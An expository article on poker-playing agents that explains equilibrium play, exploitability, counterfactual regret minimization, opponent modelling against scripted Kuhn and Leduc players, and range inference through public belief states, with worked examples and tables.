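# Equilibrium play and opponent modelling in poker agents

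## What do equilibrium play and opponent modelling mean in poker?

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on hands that their opponents cannot see. A player wins the chips at stake by holding the best hand at the end or by betting so that everyone else gives up. Game theorists call poker a game of imperfect information because no player knows the whole state of play. Artificial intelligence researchers have used it as a test problem for decades.

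A poker agent, a program that plays poker, can choose its strategy in two ways. In equilibrium play, the agent computes a strategy that no opponent can beat on average and uses it against every opponent. Poker players call such a strategy GTO, for "game theory optimal". In opponent modelling, the agent estimates how a particular opponent plays and departs from the equilibrium strategy when it expects to win more by doing so.

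### The games

Most of the research concerns heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. No-limit means that a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that researchers use. Each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips. Before the deal, the player in the dealer position puts in a forced bet of 50 chips (the small blind) and the opponent puts in 100 (the big blind). Each player then receives two private cards.

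Four betting rounds follow. The first, the pre-flop, takes place when only the private cards have been dealt. Three shared cards are then dealt face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. On their turn, a player can fold, which gives the pot to the opponent, call, which matches the opponent's bet, or raise, which matches it and adds more. When there is no bet to match, calling is known as checking and raising as betting. The round ends once both players have had a turn and their wagers are equal. The dealer acts first before the flop and second in every later round. If nobody has folded by the end of the river, both players show their cards (the showdown), and the player who can make the best five-card hand from their seven available cards wins the pot. If a player folds, neither player has to show their cards.

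After each hand, the players swap positions and go back to 20,000 chips, so every hand is a fresh sample of the same game. Limit hold'em has the same structure but fixes the size of each bet and caps the number of raises. These limits cut the number of decision points from more than 10^160 to about 10^14.

Both are too big to work through by hand, so researchers also use two toy games. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn described in 1950, has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, the ante, and gets one card. Player 1 may bet one more chip or check. After a bet, player 2 calls or folds. After a check, player 2 may check or bet one chip, and if player 2 bets, player 1 calls or folds. If nobody folds, there is a showdown and the higher card wins. The most anyone can lose is two chips.

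Leduc hold'em adds a shared card and a second betting round. Southey, Bowling and colleagues built it in *Bayes' Bluff* (2012, first presented in 2005) to keep the strategic elements of hold'em in a game small enough to compute with. The deck has six cards, a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Both players ante one chip and get one private card. After the first betting round, one shared card is dealt face up and the second round follows. Bets and raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round. A player whose card pairs the shared card wins. Otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

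### Strategies, ranges and equilibria

An information set is everything a player knows when making a decision: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It groups all the situations that the player cannot tell apart because they differ only in the opponent's cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts 12 information sets in Kuhn poker and 288 in Leduc. A strategy gives a probability to each available action at every information set, so it covers every hand the player might hold, not only the one they have. A player's range at any point in the betting is the set of hands they may hold, with a probability for each. Anyone who knows the player's strategy can work out this range.

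Write $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ for what player 1 wins per hand, on average over the deal and all random choices, when the two players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Heads-up poker is zero-sum, which means that $u_2 = -u_1$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*) \ge u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*) \quad\text{and}\quad u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*) \ge u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)$$

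for every alternative $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Each half of the pair is an equilibrium strategy. The game value, $v = u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$, is what player 1 wins on average when both sides play this way, and it comes out the same for every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. For player 2 the value is $-v$.

Kuhn poker is small enough to show this with numbers. It has a family of equilibria, which *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses as a reference point for a learning agent. Player 1 picks any number α from 0 to 1/3, bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, and always checks a queen. If player 2 bets after a check, player 1 folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen with probability α + 1/3. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to always bet or call with the king. With the queen, player 2 checks when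 possible and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, player 2 folds to a bet and bluffs one time in three after a check. The game's value to player 1 is −1/18, an average loss of one chip every 18 hands.

To see why the fractions take these values, suppose player 1 bets and player 2 holds the queen. Player 1 must have the jack or the king, and in equilibrium bets the king three times as often as the jack, so player 1's range is one quarter jack and three quarters king. If player 2 calls, they win two chips a quarter of the time and lose two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, the ante. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by calling more or less often, and so cannot exploit player 1's mixture of bluffs and strong hands.

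A best response to a strategy is whatever wins most against it. Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains beyond the game value. For a strategy of player 1,

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_1) = v - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

In the equilibrium with α = 0, player 1 always checks first. If player 1 instead bets every king and changes nothing else, a bet reveals the king, so player 2's best response is to fold every queen to it. Player 2 also bluffs with every jack after a check, because player 1 must then hold a queen and calls with it only one time in three. Player 2's winnings rise from 1/18 of a chip per hand to 4/18, and the exploitability of player 1's altered strategy is the difference, 1/6 of a chip.

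### The guarantee, and where it stops

Equilibrium strategies matter in heads-up poker because of a guarantee that takes two lines to prove. Let player 1 use $\sigma_1^*$ and let player 2 do anything at all. By the definition of an equilibrium, player 2 cannot do better against $\sigma_1^*$ than by playing $\sigma_2^*$:

$$u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2) \le u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*).$$

Whatever player 2 wins, player 1 loses, so switching to player 1's winnings flips the signs and turns the inequality round:

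$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2) \ge u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*) = v.$$

So by playing $\sigma_1^*$, player 1 wins at least the game value on average against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy. Player 1 needs no information about the opponent to get this guarantee.

The game value can favour one seat. Bowling and colleagues computed that the dealer in heads-up limit hold'em wins just under 0.09 big blinds a hand when both sides play an equilibrium. Swapping seats after each hand cancels this advantage, and only then does a guarantee of at least the game value mean that a player cannot lose on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019) include this condition in their paper on the poker program Pluribus. In large games agents compute approximate equilibria, and the guaranteed average result falls by the exploitability of the approximation. With three or more players the proof fails at the change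 of signs, because one player's loss may go to a third player.

The guarantee is a minimum, and a player can often do much better. Against the player who bets every king, player 2's equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker still wins exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand, while the best response wins 4/18. The difference of 3/18 is the exploitation gain, which is how much more an agent wins from a given opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

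Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because equilibrium play gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. The equilibrium strategy picks each option with probability 1/3. Against somebody who always plays rock, it wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, for an average of zero. It averages zero against every other opponent too, because every action has an expected value of 0 against equilibrium play (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*). A player who notices the habit and switches to paper wins every round until the opponent notices too. In poker, equilibrium play does gain from many mistakes, because they lose chips even to an opponent who isn't looking for them.

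### How agents compute an equilibrium

Most poker agents get their strategies from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007). The program plays against a copy of itself, at first at random. After each round, it calculates how much more each other action would have won at each decision, given the strategies both copies were using. The running total for an action is its regret, and the program shifts its play towards actions with high regret. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that reducing regret separately at each information set reduces it for the whole strategy. Waugh and Bagnell (2014) state in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* that if both copies bring their average regret below some small ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within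 2ε, so neither side could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy. CFR neither uses nor needs data about any opponent, such as hands from human players or rival programs.

### Two things that "reading an opponent" can mean

Poker players talk about having a "read" on someone, and the word covers two different inferences. One concerns the cards in the current hand. The player with the queen in Kuhn poker made an inference of this kind on seeing the bet, and the rule behind it is Bayes' rule. If $P(h)$ is the probability that the opponent holds hand $h$ before acting, and $\sigma(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the opponent's strategy takes action $a$ with that hand, then after seeing $a$

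$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\sigma(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\sigma(a \mid h')}.$$

To use the formula, a player needs a strategy $\sigma$ for the opponent. The player can assume an equilibrium strategy, in which case the inference does not depend on what the opponent did in earlier hands.

The other inference is about $\sigma$ itself. Over many hands, an agent can count how often this opponent bluffs, folds to a raise or calls on the river. These frequencies are the opponent's tendencies, and an opponent model is an estimate of the strategy behind them, made from observed hands or from prior data on other players. In Kuhn poker, a player 2 who has learned that player 1 never bets a jack would put a different $\sigma$ into the formula, find that the bettor's range is all kings, and fold the queen every time. Each inference can inform the other, but an agent can infer an opponent's range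 without modelling that opponent's strategy.

Southey and colleagues model this separation mathematically, with one source of uncertainty for the deal and another for the opponent's strategy. They note that tendencies are hard to learn because the opponent's cards stay hidden when a hand ends in a fold, so the learner has to weigh every hand the opponent could have held. Like most work in the field, theirs assumes a static opponent, one whose strategy does not change during the match, and they call this assumption unrealistic. Murgoci and colleagues make the same separation in a neural network, where one part processes the cards and betting of the current hand and another processes only finished hands against the same opponent. They note that agents that approximate an equilibrium discard that history.

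### Win rates and noise

Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand (mbb/hand), while players use big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). Ten mbb/hand equals 1 bb/100. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, or 75 bb/100, because they lose a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. Moravčík and colleagues say a professional aims to win 50 mbb/hand (5 bb/100), and Provost and colleagues say strong professionals win about that much. Leduc has no blinds, so *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) counts the one-chip ante as the big blind.

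It takes many hands to distinguish a win rate of this size from luck. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured a standard deviation of about 26 chips per hand in no-limit hold'em with a two-chip big blind, or 13 big blinds. In limit hold'em the figure is about 5. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so the 95% margin in no-limit is still about ±25 bb/100 after 10,000 hands, and reducing it to ±5 bb/100 takes roughly 260,000. In 2015 a team of professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. Players considered this a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

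AIVAT subtracts estimated luck from a player's score. If the river card turns a losing hand into a winning one, AIVAT subtracts the estimated value the card added. It makes a similar correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. Each correction averages out to zero, so poor value estimates remove less noise but don't favour either side. In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about two thirds, so about a tenth as many hands give the same certainty. Moravčík and colleagues cut it by 85% in their matches against professionals, enough to make 3,000 hands per person informative.

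That helps the researcher after the match more than the agent during it. Southey and colleagues note that a match against a human may last only two or three hundred hands. After 300 hands of no-limit, the 95% margin of error on a win rate measured from chips alone is close to plus or minus 150 big blinds per 100 hands, twice what a player loses by folding every hand. An agent can therefore hardly tell from its winnings whether a departure from equilibrium is helping, and has to rely on what it sees the opponent do.

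## How much does equilibrium play win from a weak player, and how much does it leave?

An equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average in a heads-up game with alternating seats. How much it wins depends on the kind of mistakes the opponent makes. *Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) separates two reasons why a strategy does badly. It may include an action that is bad in its own right, such as calling a bet with a hand that cannot win, or it may use reasonable actions in the wrong proportions, as when a player picks suitable hands to bluff with but bluffs too often. Equilibrium play wins chips from bad actions without knowing anything about the opponent, but an agent has to leave the equilibrium to profit from wrong proportions.

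### Which mistakes cost chips

Suppose player 2 uses an equilibrium strategy $\sigma_2^*$ and player 1 uses some other strategy $\sigma_1$. At each information set $I$, work out the most that player 1 could win from there against $\sigma_2^*$, and then the most that player 1 could win after choosing action $a$. The difference is the cost of the action, $c(I,a)$. It is zero for the best action and positive for any action that gives something away. Adding up the costs over a whole hand gives

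$$v - u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*) = \sum_I P(I)\sum_a \sigma_1(a \mid I)\,c(I,a),$$

where $P(I)$ is the probability that play reaches $I$. The left side is the amount that player 2 wins beyond the game value.

When an equilibrium mixes two actions, such as sometimes betting a jack and sometimes checking it, both must have a cost of zero. Otherwise the player would do better by dropping the worse one. A player can therefore mix them in the wrong proportions, or never use one of them, and still lose nothing to $\sigma_2^*$.

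### A river hand

A single decision on the river shows the size of the effect. The pot holds 100 chips. The bettor can check or bet 100, and the caller can call or fold against a bet. After a check, both players show their cards. The bettor has 40 equally likely combinations of private cards, of which 20 beat the caller's hand and 20 lose to it. The bettor always bets the 20 winners and bluffs with $k$ of the losers. The figures below count chips won from this point on, including the 100 already in the pot.

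In equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with $k = 10$ losing hands and the caller calls half the time. Calling wins 200 against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 100 against a winning hand, so against 20 winning hands and 10 bluffs it averages zero, the same as folding. A bluff wins 100 if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls, so against someone who calls half the time it also averages zero, the same as checking a losing hand.

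Now let $k$ take any value while the caller goes on calling half the time. The caller wins the pot when the bettor checks a loser, wins 200 from half of the bluffs and loses 100 to half of the winners:

$$\frac{20-k}{40}\cdot 100+\frac{k}{40}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot 200-\frac{20}{40}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot 100 = 25.$$

The $k$ cancels because the caller wins 200 half the time against each extra bluff, which averages out to the pot of 100 they would have won after a check.

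A caller who knows $k$ can do better. Always calling averages $2.5k$ and always folding averages $50-2.5k$. The best response is whichever has the higher average, and it averages $25+2.5\,|k-10|$.

| Bluffs, k | Call half the time (equilibrium) | Always call | Always fold | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 15 | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
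| 20 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The equilibrium caller wins two thirds of the maximum possible against a bettor who bluffs half as often as they should. It wins half of the maximum against a bettor who never bluffs or who bluffs with every weak hand.

Checking a winner is a different kind of mistake. The bettor collects only the pot of 100, whereas betting would collect the pot plus another 100 half the time, for an average of 150. The bettor therefore loses 50 chips each time, and the equilibrium caller gains them without noticing the mistake. If the bettor checked all 20 winners, the caller's average would double to 50, again for every value of $k$.

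The same thing happens with the roles reversed. When the bettor plays $k=10$, the caller averages 25 and the bettor 75, whether the caller never folds or always folds. A bettor who knew the caller's habit would average 100 against either player, by never bluffing the one who always calls and bluffing with all 20 losers against the one who always folds. In a real hand the caller would hold a range, including some hands too weak to beat even a bluff, and calling with those would lose chips. Calling too often against equilibrium play therefore loses chips with some hands but not with others.

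### A player who waits for the king

The river hand is only one decision, but an opponent can play an entire game without making a costly mistake. One example is a Kuhn poker player who bets and calls only with the king, and checks or folds with everything else. Poker players call someone this cautious a nit. The table gives the agent's average result, in chips, on each of the six equally likely deals. In the first seat, the agent plays the equilibrium with α = 0. The other equilibria give different results on individual deals but the same overall average.

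| Agent's card | Nit's card | Agent first, equilibrium | Agent first, best response | Agent second, equilibrium | Agent second, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Q | −1 | +1 | −1/3 | +1 |
| J | K | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | J | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Q | K | −4/3 | −1 | −4/3 | −1 |
| K | J | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| K | Q | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | −1/18 | +1/6 | +1/18 | +1/3 |

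When the equilibrium agent is in the second seat with the jack and the nit checks a queen, the agent bluffs one time in three. The nit always folds, so the agent wins one chip a third of the time and loses one otherwise, which averages −1/3. When the nit bets the king and the agent holds the queen, the agent calls one time in three, losing two chips instead of one, for an average of −4/3. Over the six deals, the agent wins 1/18 of a chip per hand in the second seat and loses 1/18 in the first. These are the game values for the two seats, and they average to zero, so equilibrium play wins nothing from this opponent.

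In the second seat, the best response folds to every bet, because the nit bets only with the king, and bets after every check, because the nit then always folds. It wins an average of 1/3 of a chip a hand. In the first seat, the best response bluffs with every jack. The bluff wins one chip from a queen and loses two to a king, an average of −1/2, while checking the jack always loses one. With the queen, checking breaks even on average and is better than betting, because the nit would call a bet only with the king. The best response wins an average of 1/6 of a chip a hand in this seat. The mean across the two seats is 0.25 chips a hand, all of which is exploitation gain.

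*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) explains the zero with a general rule about dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action never does worse, whatever the opponent does, and sometimes does better. In Kuhn poker, it is dominated to call a bet with the jack, to fold the king to a bet, or to check the king in the second seat after the opponent checks. Once both players avoid these actions, betting a queen becomes dominated too, since a jack would fold and a king would call. If one player uses an equilibrium strategy and neither takes a dominated action, player 1 loses exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Equilibrium play therefore wins nothing from the nit, who takes no dominated actions, or from a player who avoids them and tosses a coin for every other decision.

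Few actions in larger games are dominated, but many others still lose chips. Ganzfried defines a mistake as an action that no equilibrium ever uses, and counted such actions in versions of Kuhn poker with bigger decks. With 100 cards, each player has 400 actions. Only two of player 1's and three of player 2's are dominated, but 93 of each player's actions appear in no equilibrium.

### Winnings against scripted players

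Murgoci and colleagues wrote a range of weak scripted opponents to train and test their learning agent, AlphaExploitem. For each opponent, they calculated how much an equilibrium strategy wins and how much a best response wins, which is the most any agent can win on average. The results for seven of the Kuhn poker opponents appear below, in chips per hand averaged over both seats.

| Kuhn opponent | Habit | Equilibrium | Best response | Share of ceiling |
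|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen bettor | Bets and calls with every queen, never bets a king | 0.166 | 0.217 | 76% |
| Folder | Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 | 14% |
| Constant bettor | Bets every card at the first chance | 0.111 | 0.333 | 33% |
| Calling station | Bets only kings, calls with nearly everything | 0.096 | 0.375 | 26% |
| Jack bettor | Bets every jack, never bets a king | 0.036 | 0.417 | 9% |
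| Maniac | Bets every jack and king, calls with every queen | 0 | 0.250 | 0% |
| Nit | Bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 | 0% |

The folder is the easiest opponent to beat, since an agent that bets every hand wins the one-chip ante every time. Equilibrium play wins only 0.144 chips per hand because most of the folder's bad habits, including folding every queen to a bet, lose nothing against it. In the second seat, its extra winnings all come from hands where the folder checks a king, the agent bluffs with a jack, and the folder folds, losing one chip instead of winning two. That deal comes up one time in six and the agent bluffs a third of the time, so the folder makes this three-chip error once in 18 hands. This adds 3/18 to the game value of 1/18, giving 4/18, or 0.222, which matches the published figure for that seat.

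The calling station's costly mistake is calling with a jack. In the second seat the agent bets every king, and a station holding the jack pays one extra chip to see a hand it cannot beat. This also adds 3/18. The station's calls with queens add nothing.

The maniac bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen, the nit never does either, and equilibrium play breaks even against both. Across all seven opponents, equilibrium play wins an average of 0.079 chips a hand and the best response wins 0.406, so equilibrium play wins 19% of the maximum possible. The share is also 19% against another seven opponents that Murgoci and colleagues kept out of training.

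For Leduc, the equilibrium winnings are in chips per hand, while the caption for the ceilings gives big blinds. A reader can check the unit by hand using the calling station, which in Leduc never bets, raises or folds. Every hand therefore goes to a showdown, and the best response is to bet whenever one is more likely to be ahead than behind.

- With a king, the agent bets in both rounds, which puts seven chips at stake (the ante of one, then two, then four). Its chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by 2/5, so it averages 2.8 chips.
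- With a queen, the two chances are equal before the shared card, so the ante and any first-round bet average zero. Betting four chips in the second round when the shared card is a queen or a king adds 1.2.
- With a jack, the agent checks the first round and loses 0.4 on the ante. It bets the second round only when it makes a pair, which adds 0.8, for a total of 0.4.

The mean of these three results is 22/15, or 1.467 chips, which matches the published ceiling. Both sets of figures are therefore in chips, and "big blind" must mean the one-chip ante.

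| Leduc opponent | Habit | Equilibrium | Best response | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any legal action with equal probability | 0.658 | 2.375 | 28% |
| Calling station | Always checks or calls | 0.639 | 1.467 | 44% |
| Folder | Folds to 95% of bets | 0.579 | 1.093 | 53% |
| Loose-aggressive | Bets and raises often with any hand | 0.537 | 1.829 | 29% |
| Maniac | Raises about 95% of the time | 0.366 | 2.366 | 15% |
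| Aggressive fish | Raises 90% of the time at first, then mostly folds without a pair | 0.222 | 1.946 | 11% |
| Rock | Never raises in the first round, folds most weak hands | 0.219 | 0.520 | 42% |
| Nit | Folds every jack, and later folds most hands without a pair | 0.032 | 0.604 | 5% |
| Mean | | 0.407 | 1.525 | 27% |

Against the 12 Leduc opponents that Murgoci and colleagues kept out of training, equilibrium play wins an average of 0.535 chips, or 28% of the 1.920-chip ceiling. An individual player's ceiling is a poor predictor of how much equilibrium play will win. The aggressive fish's ceiling is nearly four times the rock's, but the equilibrium strategy wins about the same amount from each.

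These shares probably do not carry over to weak human players, because the scripted opponents are deliberately crude. The Leduc ones ignore even their own earlier actions in the hand. The ceiling is out of reach in practice because it assumes the agent knows the opponent's exact strategy from the first hand. AlphaExploitem, which has to learn from play, wins about 1.1 chips a hand from both groups of Leduc opponents, at least twice what equilibrium play wins but well short of the ceiling.

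### Does equilibrium play only break even?

Equilibrium play makes a profit against most of the scripted players. Poker players sometimes say that it "only breaks even", which would be true if everybody at the table played an equilibrium strategy, as *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) points out.

The cost formula shows that, with alternating seats, equilibrium play breaks even exactly when every action the opponent takes has zero cost, meaning that the opponent's strategy is a best response to the equilibrium strategy. An opponent who plays an equilibrium satisfies this condition, and so do the nit and the maniac in Kuhn poker. Every opponent satisfies it in rock-paper-scissors, which makes that game a misleading guide to poker. Brown and Sandholm make the same distinction, writing that in more complex games it may be hard even to work out how to tie against an equilibrium strategy,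 and that an opponent who chooses suboptimal actions will lose to it on average.

The scripted players fit this account. Of the 14 in Kuhn poker, three break even against equilibrium play: the nit, the maniac and one whose strategy is almost exactly an equilibrium. In Leduc, a larger but still tiny game, all 20 lose. Most lose between 0.2 and 0.8 chips a hand, while folding every hand would lose the one-chip ante each time. The nit loses only 0.03 chips a hand, which could be noise because the Leduc results come from simulations of 20,000 hands per opponent.

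The claim holds between equally good players and against a weak player whose only fault is mixing actions in the wrong proportions. It is less likely to hold in larger games, because a player has to avoid costly actions at many more decisions. A better complaint is that equilibrium play wins less than it could. In the Leduc tests, it missed almost three quarters of the available winnings.

### Some equilibria win more than others

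Every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum, but two of them can win different amounts from the same weak player. Against the folder in Kuhn poker, equilibrium play averages $1/9+\alpha/3$ chips a hand over the two seats. This is 0.111 when player 1 never bluffs (α = 0) and 0.222 when player 1 bluffs as often as an equilibrium allows (α = 1/3). The published 0.144 corresponds to α = 0.1, although Murgoci and colleagues give the value they used as 1/3. The calling station also loses more as α rises, from 0.083 to 0.125, because the agent bets more kings. But raising α from 0 to 1/3 reduces the agent's winnings against the queen bettor from 0.172 to 0.150, because this player calls every bluff when holding a queen, so no single equilibrium does best against all three.

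A mistake that loses chips against one equilibrium strategy can lose nothing against another. Suppose player 2 holds a queen and bets after player 1 checks. If player 1 has a king, player 1 calls and player 2 loses an extra chip. But with α = 1/3, player 1 bets every king and so never holds one after checking. Betting the queen then costs player 2 nothing, although it is a dominated action.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) follows Ganzfried and Sandholm in calling a strategy a "gift" if at least one equilibrium strategy profits from it. The queen bet is a gift by that definition, but an agent that uses α = 1/3 does not profit from it.

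*Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) uses small games to show why an equilibrium strategy can fail to profit from an opponent's mistakes. One reason is that it may not account for mistakes the opponent could make later. If one option ends the game in a draw and another lets the opponent choose between drawing and losing, only the second gives the player a chance to win. An equilibrium strategy may still pick either, because both lead to a draw if the opponent plays correctly.

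An equilibrium strategy may also fail to win as much as it could after the opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, player 2 hides a penny heads up or tails up, and player 1 wins one unit for guessing correctly. Player 2 may also give player 1 a unit before the guess, which no sensible player would do. The game is worth half a unit to player 1, so the gift alone puts player 1 ahead of that value, and equilibrium places no condition on how they then guess. They may always guess heads, even though they would win nothing more from an opponent who gives the gift and then hides tails.

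Čermák and colleagues then computed the best and worst equilibrium strategies against imperfect opponents in several games. The opponents were the unfinished output of game-solving algorithms and a model of human error in which larger mistakes are rarer. The best and worst equilibria differed significantly. Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions of equilibrium, called refinements, that rule out careless play of this kind. All the refinements in the study came close to the best equilibrium. To compute the simplest one, a program first finds the game value and then, among all the strategies that guarantee it, picks the one that wins most from an opponent who acts at random.

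When a poker opponent makes a bet that the equilibrium never uses, the equilibrium strategy only needs to respond well enough to make the bet unprofitable, and many responses do that. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, suggests choosing among them by assuming that the opponent makes the observed bet with some tiny probability and otherwise plays as well as possible. The agent solves the game under that assumption and lets the probability shrink towards zero. The result is still an equilibrium strategy, so it keeps the guarantee, and the method needs no record of earlier hands. In a simplified no-limit game, it selected a single equilibrium where older refinements left a continuous range of them.

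Choosing a better equilibrium does not help against every weak player. In Kuhn poker, the nit gives up nothing to an equilibrium strategy at any value of α. To win the 0.25 chips a hand available from the nit, an agent has to bluff far more often than any equilibrium does, and those bluffs would lose chips against an opponent who called more.

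## Does a strong agent need to infer what cards its opponent holds?

The best response to the nit works because the nit bets with a king and checks with anything else, so each action reveals something about their cards. Human players often try to narrow down an opponent's hand this way, but a program can play close to an equilibrium without estimating what the real opponent holds. Most strong programs do apply Bayes' rule to the hidden cards, but they base the calculation on a strategy they computed themselves.

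### From a bet to a range

In the river hand, the bettor bets all 20 winning combinations and bluffs with $k$ of the 20 losing ones. Before the bet, the caller gives each kind of hand a probability of 1/2. A winner bets with probability 1 and a loser with probability $k/20$, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{bluff}\mid\text{bet})=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac{k}{20}}{\frac12\cdot\frac{k}{20}+\frac12\cdot 1}=\frac{k}{20+k}.$$

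If the chance of a bluff is $p$, a call that wins 200 chips or loses 100 averages $300p-100$ and breaks even at $p=1/3$.

| Assumed bluffs, k | Chance that the bet is a bluff | Average from calling | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | Fold |
| 5 | 1/5 | −40 | Fold |
| 10 | 1/3 | 0 | Either |
| 15 | 3/7 | +29 | Call |
| 20 | 1/2 | +50 | Call |

The cards, the pot and the bet are the same in every row. Changing only the assumption about the bettor's strategy turns a clear fold into a clear call, so an inferred range is only as accurate as the strategy it assumes. If the bettor bluffs with five hands, a caller who assumes $k=20$ and calls every bet wins half as much as the equilibrium caller, who assumes nothing about the bettor's strategy.

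In the row for $k=10$, the caller has the bettor's range exactly right, but calling and folding have the same average payoff, so the range doesn't determine which to choose. The equilibrium caller calls half the time because the bettor could exploit any other frequency. So even a correct range is not enough to work out an equilibrium strategy for the rest of the hand. Programs that compute their strategy during play have to deal with this problem.

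### Strategies computed in advance

A program that has computed its whole strategy in advance doesn't estimate its opponent's cards during play. It looks up its own cards and the betting so far, then picks an action at random using the probabilities stored for that situation. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player can follow the equilibrium strategy of calling with the queen one time in three without estimating the bettor's card.

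The program made this inference earlier, while it was computing the list. When CFR calculates the value of an action, it averages over the hands the opponent might hold, weighting each hand by the chance that the opponent would have reached that point with it under their current strategy. The weights change as the strategies improve. By the end, each entry is a response to the range of hands held by an opponent who plays an equilibrium.

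This works only if the list fits in memory. A complete strategy for heads-up limit hold'em takes more than 200 terabytes by one estimate, and one for no-limit is far too large to list. Programs therefore solve a simplified game, which allows only a few bet sizes and sorts similar hands into groups, or buckets, that share one strategy. The resulting strategy, called a blueprint, can be far from an equilibrium of the real game. Agents that rely on their training alone are usually very exploitable, according to *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025).

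Strong no-limit programs improve on the blueprint through subgame re-solving, which means computing a new strategy for the rest of the hand during play. A poker program cannot see its opponent's cards, so it can't start this calculation from a fully known position, as a chess program can, and needs another starting point.

### Public belief states

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, start from both players' ranges. They explain the idea with a small game in which each player has one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. They then imagine that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, which makes 156 probabilities. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card.

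Both players heard the announcement, so both can use Bayes' rule to update the chance of each card after the referee acts. They always agree on 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card. These probabilities and the public actions make up the public belief state. The game with the referee has no private information, but it is strategically identical to the original as long as each player knows the other's strategy. A program can therefore search it roughly as a chess program searches positions.

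The ranges have to be part of the state because the public actions alone do not determine what a position is worth. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a three-card game, after player 1 has checked. In the equilibrium with α = 0, player 1 checks every card, so the jack, queen and king each have probability 1/3 and player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip on average from there. In the equilibrium with α = 1/3, player 1 bets every king and a third of the jacks. After a check, the range is therefore 2/5 jacks and 3/5 queens, and player 1 loses 3/5 of a chip on average. The value of the position after a check differs by more than half a chip between the two equilibria.

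ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built on this idea, learns by playing against itself. At the start of a hand, it gives every possible holding the same probability. It then looks a few actions ahead and runs CFR on that part of the game. At the edge of the look-ahead, a neural network takes both ranges as input and estimates what each possible hand is worth. Each round of CFR changes the strategies and therefore the ranges at the edge, so the program has to run the network again. When CFR finishes, the program adds the resulting values to the network's training data, moves to one of the positions at the edge and repeats the process from there. Both players are copies of the same program, so ReBeL knows both strategies and can compute both ranges exactly.

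In a real match, the true public belief state is unknown because a human opponent does not announce any probabilities. Assuming that the opponent has been following the strategy ReBeL computed for them can fail. Brown and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss counts double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player picks rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. A program might compute player 1's strategy almost perfectly, as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. If it uses those figures as player 1's range, its best reply is to play paper every time, and an opponent who expects this will play scissors.

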